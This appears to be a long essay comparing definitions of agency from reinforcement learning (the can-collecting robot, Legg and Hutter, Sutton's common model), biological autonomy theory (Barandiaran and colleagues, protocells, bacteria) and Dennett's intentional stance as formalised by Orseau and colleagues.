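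Suppose the program searches when the charge is high and recharges when it is low. Each state's value is then the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of whatever state comes next:

*V*(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 *V*(high) + 0.2 *V*(low)]

*V*(low) = 0 + 0.9 × *V*(high)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *V*(high) = 2 + 0.882 *V*(high), so *V*(high) is about 16.95 and *V*(low) is about 15.25. To check that no other policy does better, one can calculate what the program would get by making a different choice once and then going back to this policy. Waiting with a high battery would give 16.25, which is less than 16.95. The next table makes the same comparison for a low battery. Its last column repeats the calculation with a reward of 0 for a rescue instead of −3.

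| Choice when the charge is low | Value if a rescue costs 3 | Value if a rescue costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | **15.25** | 15.98 |
| Wait | 14.73 | 15.85 |
| Search | 14.34 | **16.50** |

When a rescue carries no penalty, the best policy is to always search and let the battery run flat, which gives values of 17.75 for a high battery and 16.50 for a low one. A person then has to rescue the robot about once every seven or eight decisions. The policy works because a rescue restores the charge just as a trip to the charger does, and the robot has a 60% chance of finding more cans first. In the long run it collects about 1.73 cans per decision, compared with 1.67 under the more careful policy. The best policy changes when the reward for a rescue falls to about −0.71.

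The robot, its battery and the office are the same in both cases. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent, so the battery belongs to the environment, and a flat battery is just another event there. Only the reward can lead the program to keep the robot running.

The example may make running flat seem too harmless, because somebody always rescues the robot. If the robot shut down forever instead, with no penalty, searching with a low battery would be worth only about 9.4, compared with 15.25 for recharging. The program would then protect the battery without any special reward for doing so, but only because a robot that has shut down can't collect cans. If every step brought a reward of −1 whatever the program did, the best policy would be to run the battery flat as soon as possible.

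### Agents as functions of their history

An MDP assumes that the agent can observe the environment's state. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) used a more general definition without this assumption, because they wanted to compare machines of every kind and could not presuppose particular senses, hardware or surroundings. They needed an agent, an environment and a goal, and the goal was the hardest to specify. Building it into the agent would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language, which would exclude even dogs and cats. They therefore added a signal with the simplest possible meaning, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

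In Legg and Hutter's notation, *π*(*a*₃ | *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*₃ in the third cycle, given the observations, rewards and actions so far. The agent is the function *π*, which assigns these probabilities for every possible history. The environment is a similar function that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent arrives at its probabilities. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical optimal agent, belongs to the same framework.

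Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, give a compact version. They start with an interface, which consists of a finite set *A* of actions and a finite set *O* of observations. A history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, and *H* is the set of all histories. An agent *λ* and an environment *e* are then functions:

*λ*: *H* → Δ(*A*)

*e*: *H* × *A* → Δ(*O*)

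Here Δ(*A*) is the set of all probability distributions over the actions. The agent maps a history to probabilities for its next action. The environment *e* maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation. Because *e* can depend on the entire past, it need not have the Markov property.

No real machine can store an endless history, so Abel and colleagues also define a bounded agent. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule *u* for updating the state, and a policy that chooses actions from it:

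*s*ₜ = *u*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

This closely resembles Poole and Mackworth's controller, with its functions "remember" and "command". Here *s* stands for everything about the agent, including its memory, parameters and learning rule, rather than for the state of the environment, as in an MDP. Learning is therefore one way of updating *s*, and the scheme covers game-playing systems such as DQN and MuZero.

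These definitions exclude very little. One of Legg and Hutter's examples of an agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability forever, whatever has happened before. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definitions also fail to distinguish agents from environments. Swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. One could equally well describe the office as an agent that observes the robot's choices and responds with battery readings.

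The same paper suggests a stricter test, which requires both plasticity and empowerment. Plasticity is the degree to which a system's past observations influence its actions, and empowerment is the degree to which its actions influence its later observations. The random agent fails because it has no plasticity. The payroll program has plasticity but lacks empowerment as long as its payments don't change its records. The empowerment condition is essentially Franklin and Graesser's feedback clause with a way to measure it.

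The test doesn't remove the symmetry, though. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So whenever a system meets both conditions, its environment does too, and the office still counts as an agent. Something else has to distinguish an agent from its environment, and the obvious candidate is the goal.

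### Compared with the software-agent definitions

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) says that a decision maker essentially acts with some autonomy, is sensitive to its input, and has a purposeful effect on its future input. Franklin and Graesser's definition has similar elements. Reinforcement learning and the software-agent definitions therefore both describe agents that sense, act and influence what they sense later, although the bare functions above do not require that influence.

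Reinforcement learning adds a numerical goal and, usually, learning. An agent may not have to learn, although Sutton and Barto's wording suggests that it does. The program that solves the robot's problem needs only a fixed rule, which is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate this rule, as above, and install it without the agent learning anything. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, describes a common pattern in which an agent searches for a good policy, stops learning, and runs the fixed policy once deployed.

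Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think this pattern comes from relying too heavily on MDPs. If the environment is an MDP of the usual kind, there is a best policy, and the agent can stop learning once it finds it. But the real world is too large for any agent to represent and never returns to an earlier state. Bowling and Elelimy therefore describe an agent as having three parts: a summary of its history, a set of policies that act on this summary, and a learning rule that keeps choosing among the policies as experience accumulates. They treat all of the agent's past experience as training and test the agent on all its future experience.

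An account of how agents ought to work in a changing world does not make learning a condition of being an agent. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) want agents to learn at every step, with no special training period, yet they accept that a component for summarizing experience and a policy for choosing actions can together serve as a minimal agent. It seems best to treat learning as something most interesting agents do.

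Reinforcement learning also drops several of the software researchers' conditions, including social ability and initiative. Any other agents are part of the environment, and Sutton and colleagues treat their presence as a special case. The agent supplies an action at every step, and doing nothing counts as an action, like the robot's choice to wait, so the framework has no separate category for acting unprompted.

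Franklin and Graesser also required an agent to be part of its environment. Reinforcement learning defines the environment as everything outside the agent, and only the signals connect the two. Under this definition, Franklin and Graesser's robot with only visual sensors remains an agent in a dark room, though its observations no longer help it solve its problem.

These omissions are deliberate, and the best argument for them is that they let the definition cover so many problems. Legg and Hutter say that the framework can describe seemingly any kind of learning or control problem. Control engineers use the same framework but call the agent a "controller" and the environment a "plant". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) applies it to mathematical discovery, where the state includes the propositions, proofs and abstractions known so far, and actions add or remove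 them. Requiring a body, a physical location or a language for talking to other agents would make such uses awkward or impossible.

This generality is useful because results carry over from one problem to another. For example, every finite MDP has at least one best policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, and a standard method called dynamic programming can find it. This is why comparing a few fixed policies was enough for the robot. The theorem also applies to a bioreactor or a board game if a finite MDP describes it. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that the framework may not represent every decision problem usefully.

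This is a strong argument for using the abstraction to state and solve problems, but a much weaker one for treating it as a theory of agents. The framework allows almost anything to be the agent, so we learn little from it about what agents have in common.

### Many models of environments, none of agents

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make a similar complaint about what they call the "environment spotlight". They say it is easy to name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its many variants, but there is no clear answer for an agent.

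Abel and colleagues think reinforcement learning lacks a model of agents as general as the MDP is for environments. An MDP models a whole family of problems, whereas a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, is only one procedure an agent might use. Without a general model of agents, they say, researchers struggle even to define familiar types, such as "model-based" agents, which predict the results of their actions, and "model-free" agents, which do not. Researchers also find it harder to study how limited resources or a body affect agents in general. Abel and colleagues want the field to keep its models of environments and also look for general laws about agents, if there are any.

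The robot illustrates the imbalance. Its environment takes seven rows of probabilities and rewards to describe, while the resulting agent is a two-line rule. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) suggests that the idea of goals as reward is the nearest the standard framework comes to a theory of the agent. If so, it is odd that this theory relies on reward, which usually comes from the environment.

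Abel and colleagues count the history-based definition as one model of an agent, but it doesn't fully answer their complaint, which is partly that the field has no general account of what happens between input and output. The definition gives only the relation between the two.

Sutton's 2022 paper, which Abel and colleagues cite with approval, proposes such an account. Sutton looked for what psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience have in common in their descriptions of a decision maker. The rule was to include only what is relevant to many or all of these fields, and nothing specific to our world, such as vision, three-dimensional space, language or other agents. The resulting "common model" has four parts:

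- *Perception* combines the stream of observations and actions into a summary of the situation, which Sutton calls the subjective state. For a program playing Atari video games, this might be the last four frames and the latest action.
- The *reactive policy* quickly turns the subjective state into an action.
- The *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state, as the values of 16.95 and 15.25 do for the robot.
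- The *transition model* predicts which state would follow each action. The agent can use it to plan, by trying out actions in imagination and adjusting its policy.

Sutton admits that few agents have all four parts fully developed, and that the model leaves out curiosity, exploration, and sub-tasks that an agent sets for itself. Sutton considers these sub-tasks important, but too few of the fields have accepted them. Sutton intends the model as a reference point, so that researchers can explain how a new design differs from it. The Alberta Plan uses it this way, starting from the common model and allowing several policies and value functions instead of one of each.

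The common model is more informative than a bare function because it includes claims about what is inside a capable agent. But it would be a poor test of agenthood, since neither the robot with its fixed two-line rule nor a thermostat has a value function or transition model. Sutton's more modest statement of what is essential to a decision maker works better as a test.

A more recent proposal uses only a system's inputs and outputs. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) group all the histories after which the system would respond in the same way to every possible series of future observations. Each group becomes one state of the "canonical agent model", the smallest model of its kind that predicts the system's actions as well as possible. Swapping actions and observations gives the matching model of the environment.

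The two models can differ greatly in size. In one of their examples, the environment contains a hidden bit that the agent can reset at random or hold fixed, and each observation is an unreliable reading of that bit. An agent that held the bit fixed could collect evidence about it indefinitely, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. The agent in the example has three memory states and never holds the bit more than twice in a row, so a finite model describes it completely.

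This partly answers the complaint, because it gives agents a standard model that is as general as the one for environments and independent of any particular algorithm. But it applies to anything with inputs and outputs, including Legg and Hutter's random agent, whose canonical model has a single state. Baltieri and colleagues have found a good way to describe whatever is in the agent's position, but they leave open what should count as an agent.

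### Which test systems qualify

The can-collecting robot fits every version of the definition if "agent" means the program that decides when to search, wait and recharge. The arm, wheels and battery are then part of the environment.

A thermostat is an agent in the history-based sense, because it maps temperature readings to turning the heating on or off. It has no reward signal, but an engineer could easily write one, such as a penalty for each degree between the room temperature and the set temperature. Sutton remarks that rewards handle maintenance goals like this better than the older idea of a goal as a state to reach, since maintaining a temperature has no end point. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so it fails Sutton and Barto's definition if one takes "learner" literally.

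The payroll program also maps a history to actions, with one step each month, so it is an agent in the general sense. It does not fit Sutton's description of a decision maker, just as it did not meet Franklin and Graesser's feedback clause. Even a program that only writes random numbers to a file would satisfy the general definition, so satisfying it does little to distinguish the payroll program.

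The bacterium has both plasticity and empowerment, but nobody sends it a reward, and it isn't obvious what reward a biologist should assign to it. Hamidi and Deacon describe a simple bacterium as having several goals at once, including finding food and keeping its temperature, acidity and water balance within limits. They see each goal as a constraint to satisfy, and doubt that a single number to maximize could represent them all. The bacterium therefore easily fits the general definition of an agent but may not fit the textbook one well.

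*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies reinforcement-learning terms directly to the coding agent. The policy is the language model's parameters, the history is the record of its interaction with the environment, and the actions are mostly tokens, the pieces of text the model generates. On this reading, the files and the terminal are part of the environment. The history in that definition includes a reward at every step, which makes sense during training. In ordinary use, such as when a person asks for a bug fix, the system receives no numerical reward. It can still choose actions without one, just as the robot can once its policy is fixed.

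Requiring an agent to have a goal excludes few systems unless the definition also says what counts as having one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since every policy then does equally well. The paper also mentions a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One can still describe the thermostat as having that temperature as its goal.

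## Agents as systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues make the requirement of a goal much stricter, because they want both the goal and the boundary around the system to come from the system itself. They start from a description they expect to be uncontroversial, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions. An agent must be a distinct individual, it must be the active source of its interactions with the environment (which they call interactional asymmetry), and it must regulate those interactions by its own norms. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

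### Individuality

People can draw a boundary around any collection of things. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" because somebody finds it useful to group them. Forces hold an atomic nucleus together without anyone's help. A clock's parts are also physically connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on people using it to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots are usually treated as agents for similar reasons: their parts move together, and the whole does something its designers consider useful.

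Suppose every agent's boundary depended on an observer. The observer is also an agent, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on forever. The regress stops only if some systems distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that people give an artifact its identity and can do so only because they already have one.

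The argument shows that some agents must have boundaries that nobody else drew, but not that all of them must. A chain of observers could end with a person, who is self-defining, and that person could draw a boundary around a robot. To exclude the robot, one also has to assume that an agent's boundary can't be drawn by someone else. That assumption is reasonable if agency is supposed to be a fact about the robot that doesn't depend on an observer, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues are looking for.

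### Interactional asymmetry

Every system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but an agent is supposed to do more. Stuart Kauffman and others proposed that an agent gathers energy and channels it into its own activity. A cell does this when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when water floods in and bursts it. But a gliding bird seems to be acting even though it gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with only slight movements of its wings.

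Another proposal treats a system as the source of an interaction if changes inside it regularly precede and predict changes outside it. Statistical measures of this kind usually assume that the data are statistically stable over time and that the interactions are roughly linear, which often isn't true. They also work poorly for the cliff diver, because an observer would need a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls to detect the split second in which they differ.

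Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causing the whole event. An agent modulates its coupling with the environment, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. They express this with three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

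*S* is the agent's state, *E* is the environment's state, and *Q* is the set of conditions that shape their interaction. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both states. The third breaks the symmetry because, for a certain interval *T*, the agent's state changes *p*, some part of *Q*, while the environment typically has no comparable effect.

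Before the dive, the ground supports the diver, and this support is the condition *p*. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in *S*, removes it. Gravity and air resistance then dominate, and the first two equations describe the descent. On flat ground the same movements would have produced only a small hop, so what an agent does also depends on the rest of *Q*. The bird is a similar case, because a slight tilt of its wing changes how the wind carries it.

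This condition excludes someone whom the wind blows off the cliff. It less clearly excludes someone who stumbles, because the stumbler's own muscles also changed *p*. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry doesn't capture how an action aims at an outcome, and leave that to the third condition.

They also acknowledge that whether a system modulates its coupling, according to the equations, depends on how the modeler describes it. One modeler can treat a thermostat's heater setting as a condition *p* that the thermostat changes, and then the thermostat modulates its coupling with the room. Another can include the setting in *S* as one more variable, and then the first two equations are enough to describe the system. Barandiaran and colleagues would like a more principled criterion, though Abel and colleagues argue that no condition of this kind can be free of such choices.

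### Normativity

A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of their tremors, so the first two conditions are met, but the tremors are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a norm is missing. The tremors are not directed at anything, so they cannot succeed or fail, just as a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. An agent's modulation of its coupling with its environment is regulation because the agent changes the coupling to satisfy some norm and can fail to do so.

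The standard for whether an agent's action succeeds or fails has to follow from the nature of the agent itself, so a standard chosen by an observer is not enough. A neurologist could score tremors by how regular they are, but a tremor that scored well still wouldn't be something the patient did.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Distinct individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
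|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No; the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No; the cell's organization does not drive the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No; the mother drives the interaction | Yes; warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within viable limits | No |
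| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten, like a patient on an operating table, shows that something can be good for a system by the system's own standard without being something the system does. None of the five cases fails only the individuality condition, and on this account none could, because activity and norms have to belong to some individual. A machine would have been a useful sixth case, since many machines look active and purposeful although a designer set their boundaries.

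### From a cell to a definition

The conditions describe what an agent is like, but not what sort of organization could produce one. Barandiaran, who restates the same three conditions in 2025, approaches this question through simpler things that persist. A rock persists without doing anything, whereas a tornado lasts only while energy flows through it, and its pattern of motion helps keep it going. This gives the tornado a rudimentary identity, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below, likewise vanish when the heat is gone.

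Chemical systems can do more, because different molecules can contribute in different ways. Barandiaran's example is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, which runs on three reactions:

*A* → *B* + *W*

*B* → *C* + *M*

*C* + *F* → 2*A*

*F* is food from outside, *W* is waste, and the *M* molecules assemble into a membrane. Over one cycle, one *A* and one *F* become two *A*s, one *W* and one *M*, so the network produces more of its own ingredients and its own membrane. The membrane keeps the ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue, and the reactions replace the membrane molecules that decay.

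*B* has to produce *M* fast enough to repair the membrane. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle running. These requirements are viability norms, which are standards of success set by what a system needs to keep existing. They follow from the arrangement itself, so nobody outside the protocell has to choose them. The protocell meets the remaining condition in a minimal way when its membrane adjusts the flow of food and waste to keep the cell intact, and a cell that swims toward food meets it more clearly.

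Barandiaran and colleagues generalize from living cells to a definition that leaves out the chemistry. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if:

1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*, in the biological sense of "autonomous":
   - *S* is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any process would tend to run down if isolated from the rest.
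   - *E* consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect *S* and that *S* affects.
   - *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* itself specifies and which depend in turn on *E*.
2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively:
   - *S* alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The alteration contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up *S*.

None of these clauses mentions sensing, acting or goals, so the definition avoids the circularity its authors found in 1990s definitions. The network of dependencies defines the boundary, the conditions for keeping the network going set the norms, and adaptive modulation creates the asymmetry.

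The system also determines what its environment is. Two cells with different metabolisms can float in the same drop of water and have different environments, because a sugar that feeds one may make no difference to the other. Everything in the drop is part of the cells' surroundings, but only some of it matters to either cell. Read literally, however, the clause about *E* excludes the sun from a plant's environment, because the plant affects the light that reaches its leaves but not the sun itself.

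The criterion for the boundary also has odd results. A beaver's dam protects the beaver and would fall apart without the beaver's repairs. By the first clause, the dam's upkeep could belong to the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

They say that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive, but they don't say it is necessary. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, social habits, or loops from sensing to movement and back. An organism may contain several such networks at different scales, but each network's continued existence must depend on what it does.

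### The thermostat, the payroll program, the robot and the bacterium

The definition from Barandiaran and colleagues excludes an ordinary thermostat, though they don't discuss thermostats themselves. The thermostat's metal strip, switch and wiring would last just as well in separate boxes, so they don't form a network of processes that keep one another going. Unlike a tornado, a thermostat corrects deviations from a standard, but that standard is a temperature chosen to suit the householder, and maintaining it makes no difference to the thermostat's own survival.

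The payroll program fails more clearly, since it sits unchanged on a disk for most of the month. The company that uses it is a better candidate for an agent, because wages keep people working and their work brings in the money for wages. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups, and some combinations of a person and a device, can meet all three conditions without being alive as wholes, but only because they have living parts. On that view, the payroll program might help maintain an agent without being one itself.

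The can-collecting robot recharges itself, which makes it look closer to an organism, but it does not need the charge to stay in existence. A flat battery leaves its arm, wheels and program intact, and a person can get it going again. The robot protects its battery only when the engineers' reward makes this worthwhile. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies external norms, for example by optimizing a fixed function, should not be treated as a model of agency. Barandiaran's later paper adds that machines such as robots need people for their design and continued existence, so they are a poor starting point for explaining agency.

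The bacterium qualifies as an agent, but the table specifies one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. According to Egbert and colleagues, all simulation models until 2010 treated chemotaxis as independent of metabolism. In such models, a fixed circuit links the receptors to the flagella and works the same way whether the cell is starving or well fed.

Under the numbered clauses, such a cell is still an agent when it swims toward usable sugar, because swimming helps to maintain it. But Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the regulation must come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's condition acts on the agent like an outside constraint. A bacterium with a fixed circuit fails this requirement, and so do animal reflexes, though the paper leaves the status of reflexes unresolved. The requirement seems too strict, since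 it would exclude much of what animals do from counting as action.

*Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour* (Egbert, 2023) describes a mechanism that would meet even the footnote's requirement. An organism that is sensitive to its own metabolic state can keep doing what it has been doing while it is healthy and change its behavior otherwise, so it doesn't need a separate detector for each food or poison. The metabolism that sets the norm also guides the behavior. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) distinguishes setting a norm from following it. Every living bacterium has viability norms, but perhaps only some of its swimming is sensitive to them.

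### Cells only, or other systems too

Other theorists in the same tradition tie agency more closely to chemistry. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno had earlier restricted minimal autonomous agents to chemical systems that actively constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest that could exist, whether it arose naturally or in a laboratory. He argues that engineers looking for the simplest possible agent will need to study how biology produced agents.

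Moreno calls a system autonomous if it maintains itself, and an agent if it also changes its surroundings to its own benefit. Soto and Sonnenschein build on this account in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) and conclude that only cells can show minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which cannot do anything without a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves. They think AI is unlikely to qualify because it could not produce its own hardware, and because it is unclear whether the machine or its maker would judge the machine's success.

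In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) give a reason to look beyond metabolism, at least within organisms. In the simplest organisms, sensing and moving are themselves metabolic processes, and only an observer separates them from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Some larger organisms that depend on movement develop a specialized system for sensing and moving. This system still relies on metabolism for its upkeep, but its operation is no longer metabolic. If behavior can have its own organization, that organization might also have its own norms.

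*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) tests this idea in a simulation of a simple robot. A medium that changes with use connects the robot's sensors to its motors. The medium records how the robot moves in each situation and makes the robot more likely to move that way again. Patterns of movement strengthen with repetition and fade with disuse, so a pattern that keeps returning the robot to the same situations sustains itself, as a habit does. The candidate for agency is this habit-like pattern rather than the robot. Egbert argues that some structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist.

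A cell does not choose the rate at which its membrane decays, so it may not count against the pattern that it is fragile only because a programmer made unused patterns fade. The simulation gives some support to the claim that the definition can apply outside chemistry, though a habit with no body of its own may not be what people mean by an agent. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) makes a related case for robots. It argues that those who require metabolism generalize from the agents we know to all possible agents, and that neither evidence nor concepts justify this step. The argument seems right, though limited, because all the cells we know share a common ancestry and are therefore a narrow sample for judging what is possible.

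### Condition of agency or source of goals

The definition may be too broad. In a candle flame, heat melts and vaporizes the wax, the vapor burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process depends on another and soon stops without it. The flame also changes its surroundings in a way that helps keep it burning, because the hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. Under a literal reading of the definition, the flame seems to be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude it because they say elsewhere in the paper that an agent must compensate for deviations from its norm, and nothing in the flame acts to counter a draft that could put it out. This requirement should be part of the definition.

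The last clause also has difficulty with failure. Suppose a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient into a poison it cannot detect. Its swimming does not help maintain it, so the clause would imply that it was not acting. Yet norms are supposed to allow for failure, so an agent should be able to act and still fall short of them. The sensible remedy is to apply the clause to what the cell's swimming generally does, not to each swim.

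Human actions are harder to fit into this definition. Lighting a cigarette harms the smoker's body, but Barandiaran and colleagues can still count it as agency because their definition requires only that behavior maintain *some* of the system's processes, which can include a habit or a pattern of brain activity. A person may also drown while trying to save a stranger. One could say that the attempt preserved the person's values or sense of self to the end, but if any motive can count as something that maintains itself, the condition no longer excludes much.

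McGann, in *Situated Agency*, doubts that norms lie inside individuals. Whether a tailor has cut a piece of cloth well depends on the fabric, the tools, the customs of the trade and the fashions of the time. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms begin outside the individual, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure in meeting them. This is a considerable concession, because an agent that adopts norms from its trade acts on some standards that don't come from its own survival.

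It therefore seems better to treat self-maintenance as one source of goals than as a condition of all agency. Self-maintenance explains how a standard of success can exist without a designer or observer, which the software-agent and reinforcement-learning definitions do not address. But it does not rule out a goal from another source becoming a system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues present their account as a definition of minimal agency and do not expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word.

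Software might satisfy the definition more easily than the definition's biological origins suggest. Suppose two programs run on different servers and each restarts the other when it crashes. Alone, each would run only until its first crash. Suppose they also move to other servers when their own become unreliable. The two running programs then depend on each other, and they change their relation to the environment in a way that keeps them running.

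The pair of programs has a fair claim to meet the definition, even if all they ever do is restart each other, because the definition requires only that the processes within the network support one another. Soto and Sonnenschein would object that the pair doesn't make its own hardware or electricity, but an animal doesn't make its own oxygen either. Somebody could also restart the programs from stored copies years after both had stopped, whereas a dead cell stays dead. Yet some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive, so the ability to restart does not rule out agency. A chess program that beats every human player does not meet the definition, because its continued running doesn't depend on how it plays.

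## Agents identified by explanation or by causal test

Most people would explain a chess program's moves by saying it is trying to win, whether or not winning helps keep it running. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on this kind of explanation. An observer who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, while one who takes the physical stance uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. On this account, a system is an agent to the extent that an observer can predict its behavior well by taking the intentional stance.

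Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples that go back to Dennett. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer such as AlphaGo, whose policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

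Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies similar reasoning to current software. He thinks calculators and compilers don't have goals, but says that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly, by saying which outputs follow which inputs. They call it an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and works out the outputs from that. The observer begins by giving the two descriptions equal probability, then records the system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

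P(agent | *x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*, agent) / [P(*y* | *x*, agent) + P(*y* | *x*, device)]

Each term on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses, such as all the goals on the observer's list.

The experiments use a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell it faces. There are 24 such situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible fixed rules, more than 10¹⁴. A device can also depart from its rule. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the four balloons, and it usually takes a shortest route but makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

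For example, suppose the triangle is already facing right, takes ten steps along an empty corridor and reaches the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The probability that the goal is red is 1/4. Averaged over all possible error rates, the probability of ten correct moves in a row is 1/11, so the agent description gives the path a probability of 1/44. Under the device description, the observer has to learn what the triangle does in each situation. The first move is a one-in-four guess, and the observer becomes more confident as the move is repeated, which gives the first nine steps a probability of 1/220. The last step is a new situation, because the triangle now faces a balloon, so it adds another factor of 1/4 and brings the path's probability to 1/880. The agent description is therefore 20 times as likely, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 20/21, or about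 0.95.

The table shows results from Orseau and colleagues. The scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
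| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The path to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The results also depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The path that switches between balloons has an agent score of 30.30 if agents are assumed to change their goals sometimes. If they never do, the score is 92.14 and the device description scores better. The result for the wall-following path might also change if the list of goals, which contains only balloons, included "keep away from walls". Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the probability subjective.

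A different difficulty arises if the devices include every possible computer program. One of those programs consists of a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device with little added complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs. But they point out that everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time an agent spends planning, and they propose a handicap for agents to compensate. The right size for that handicap is not obvious.

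### A goal for every behavior

Every system would pass a test that asked only whether some goal fits its behavior, without comparing descriptions, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior. With such a reward, nothing the can-collecting robot did could count as a mistake. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues trace this point to inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior.

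Excluding the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every series of inputs. The theorist looks for an environment and a goal that would make these responses optimal. The goal is always to maximize the chance that some event happens at least once. The environment represents what the system "believes", so it need not resemble the real one.

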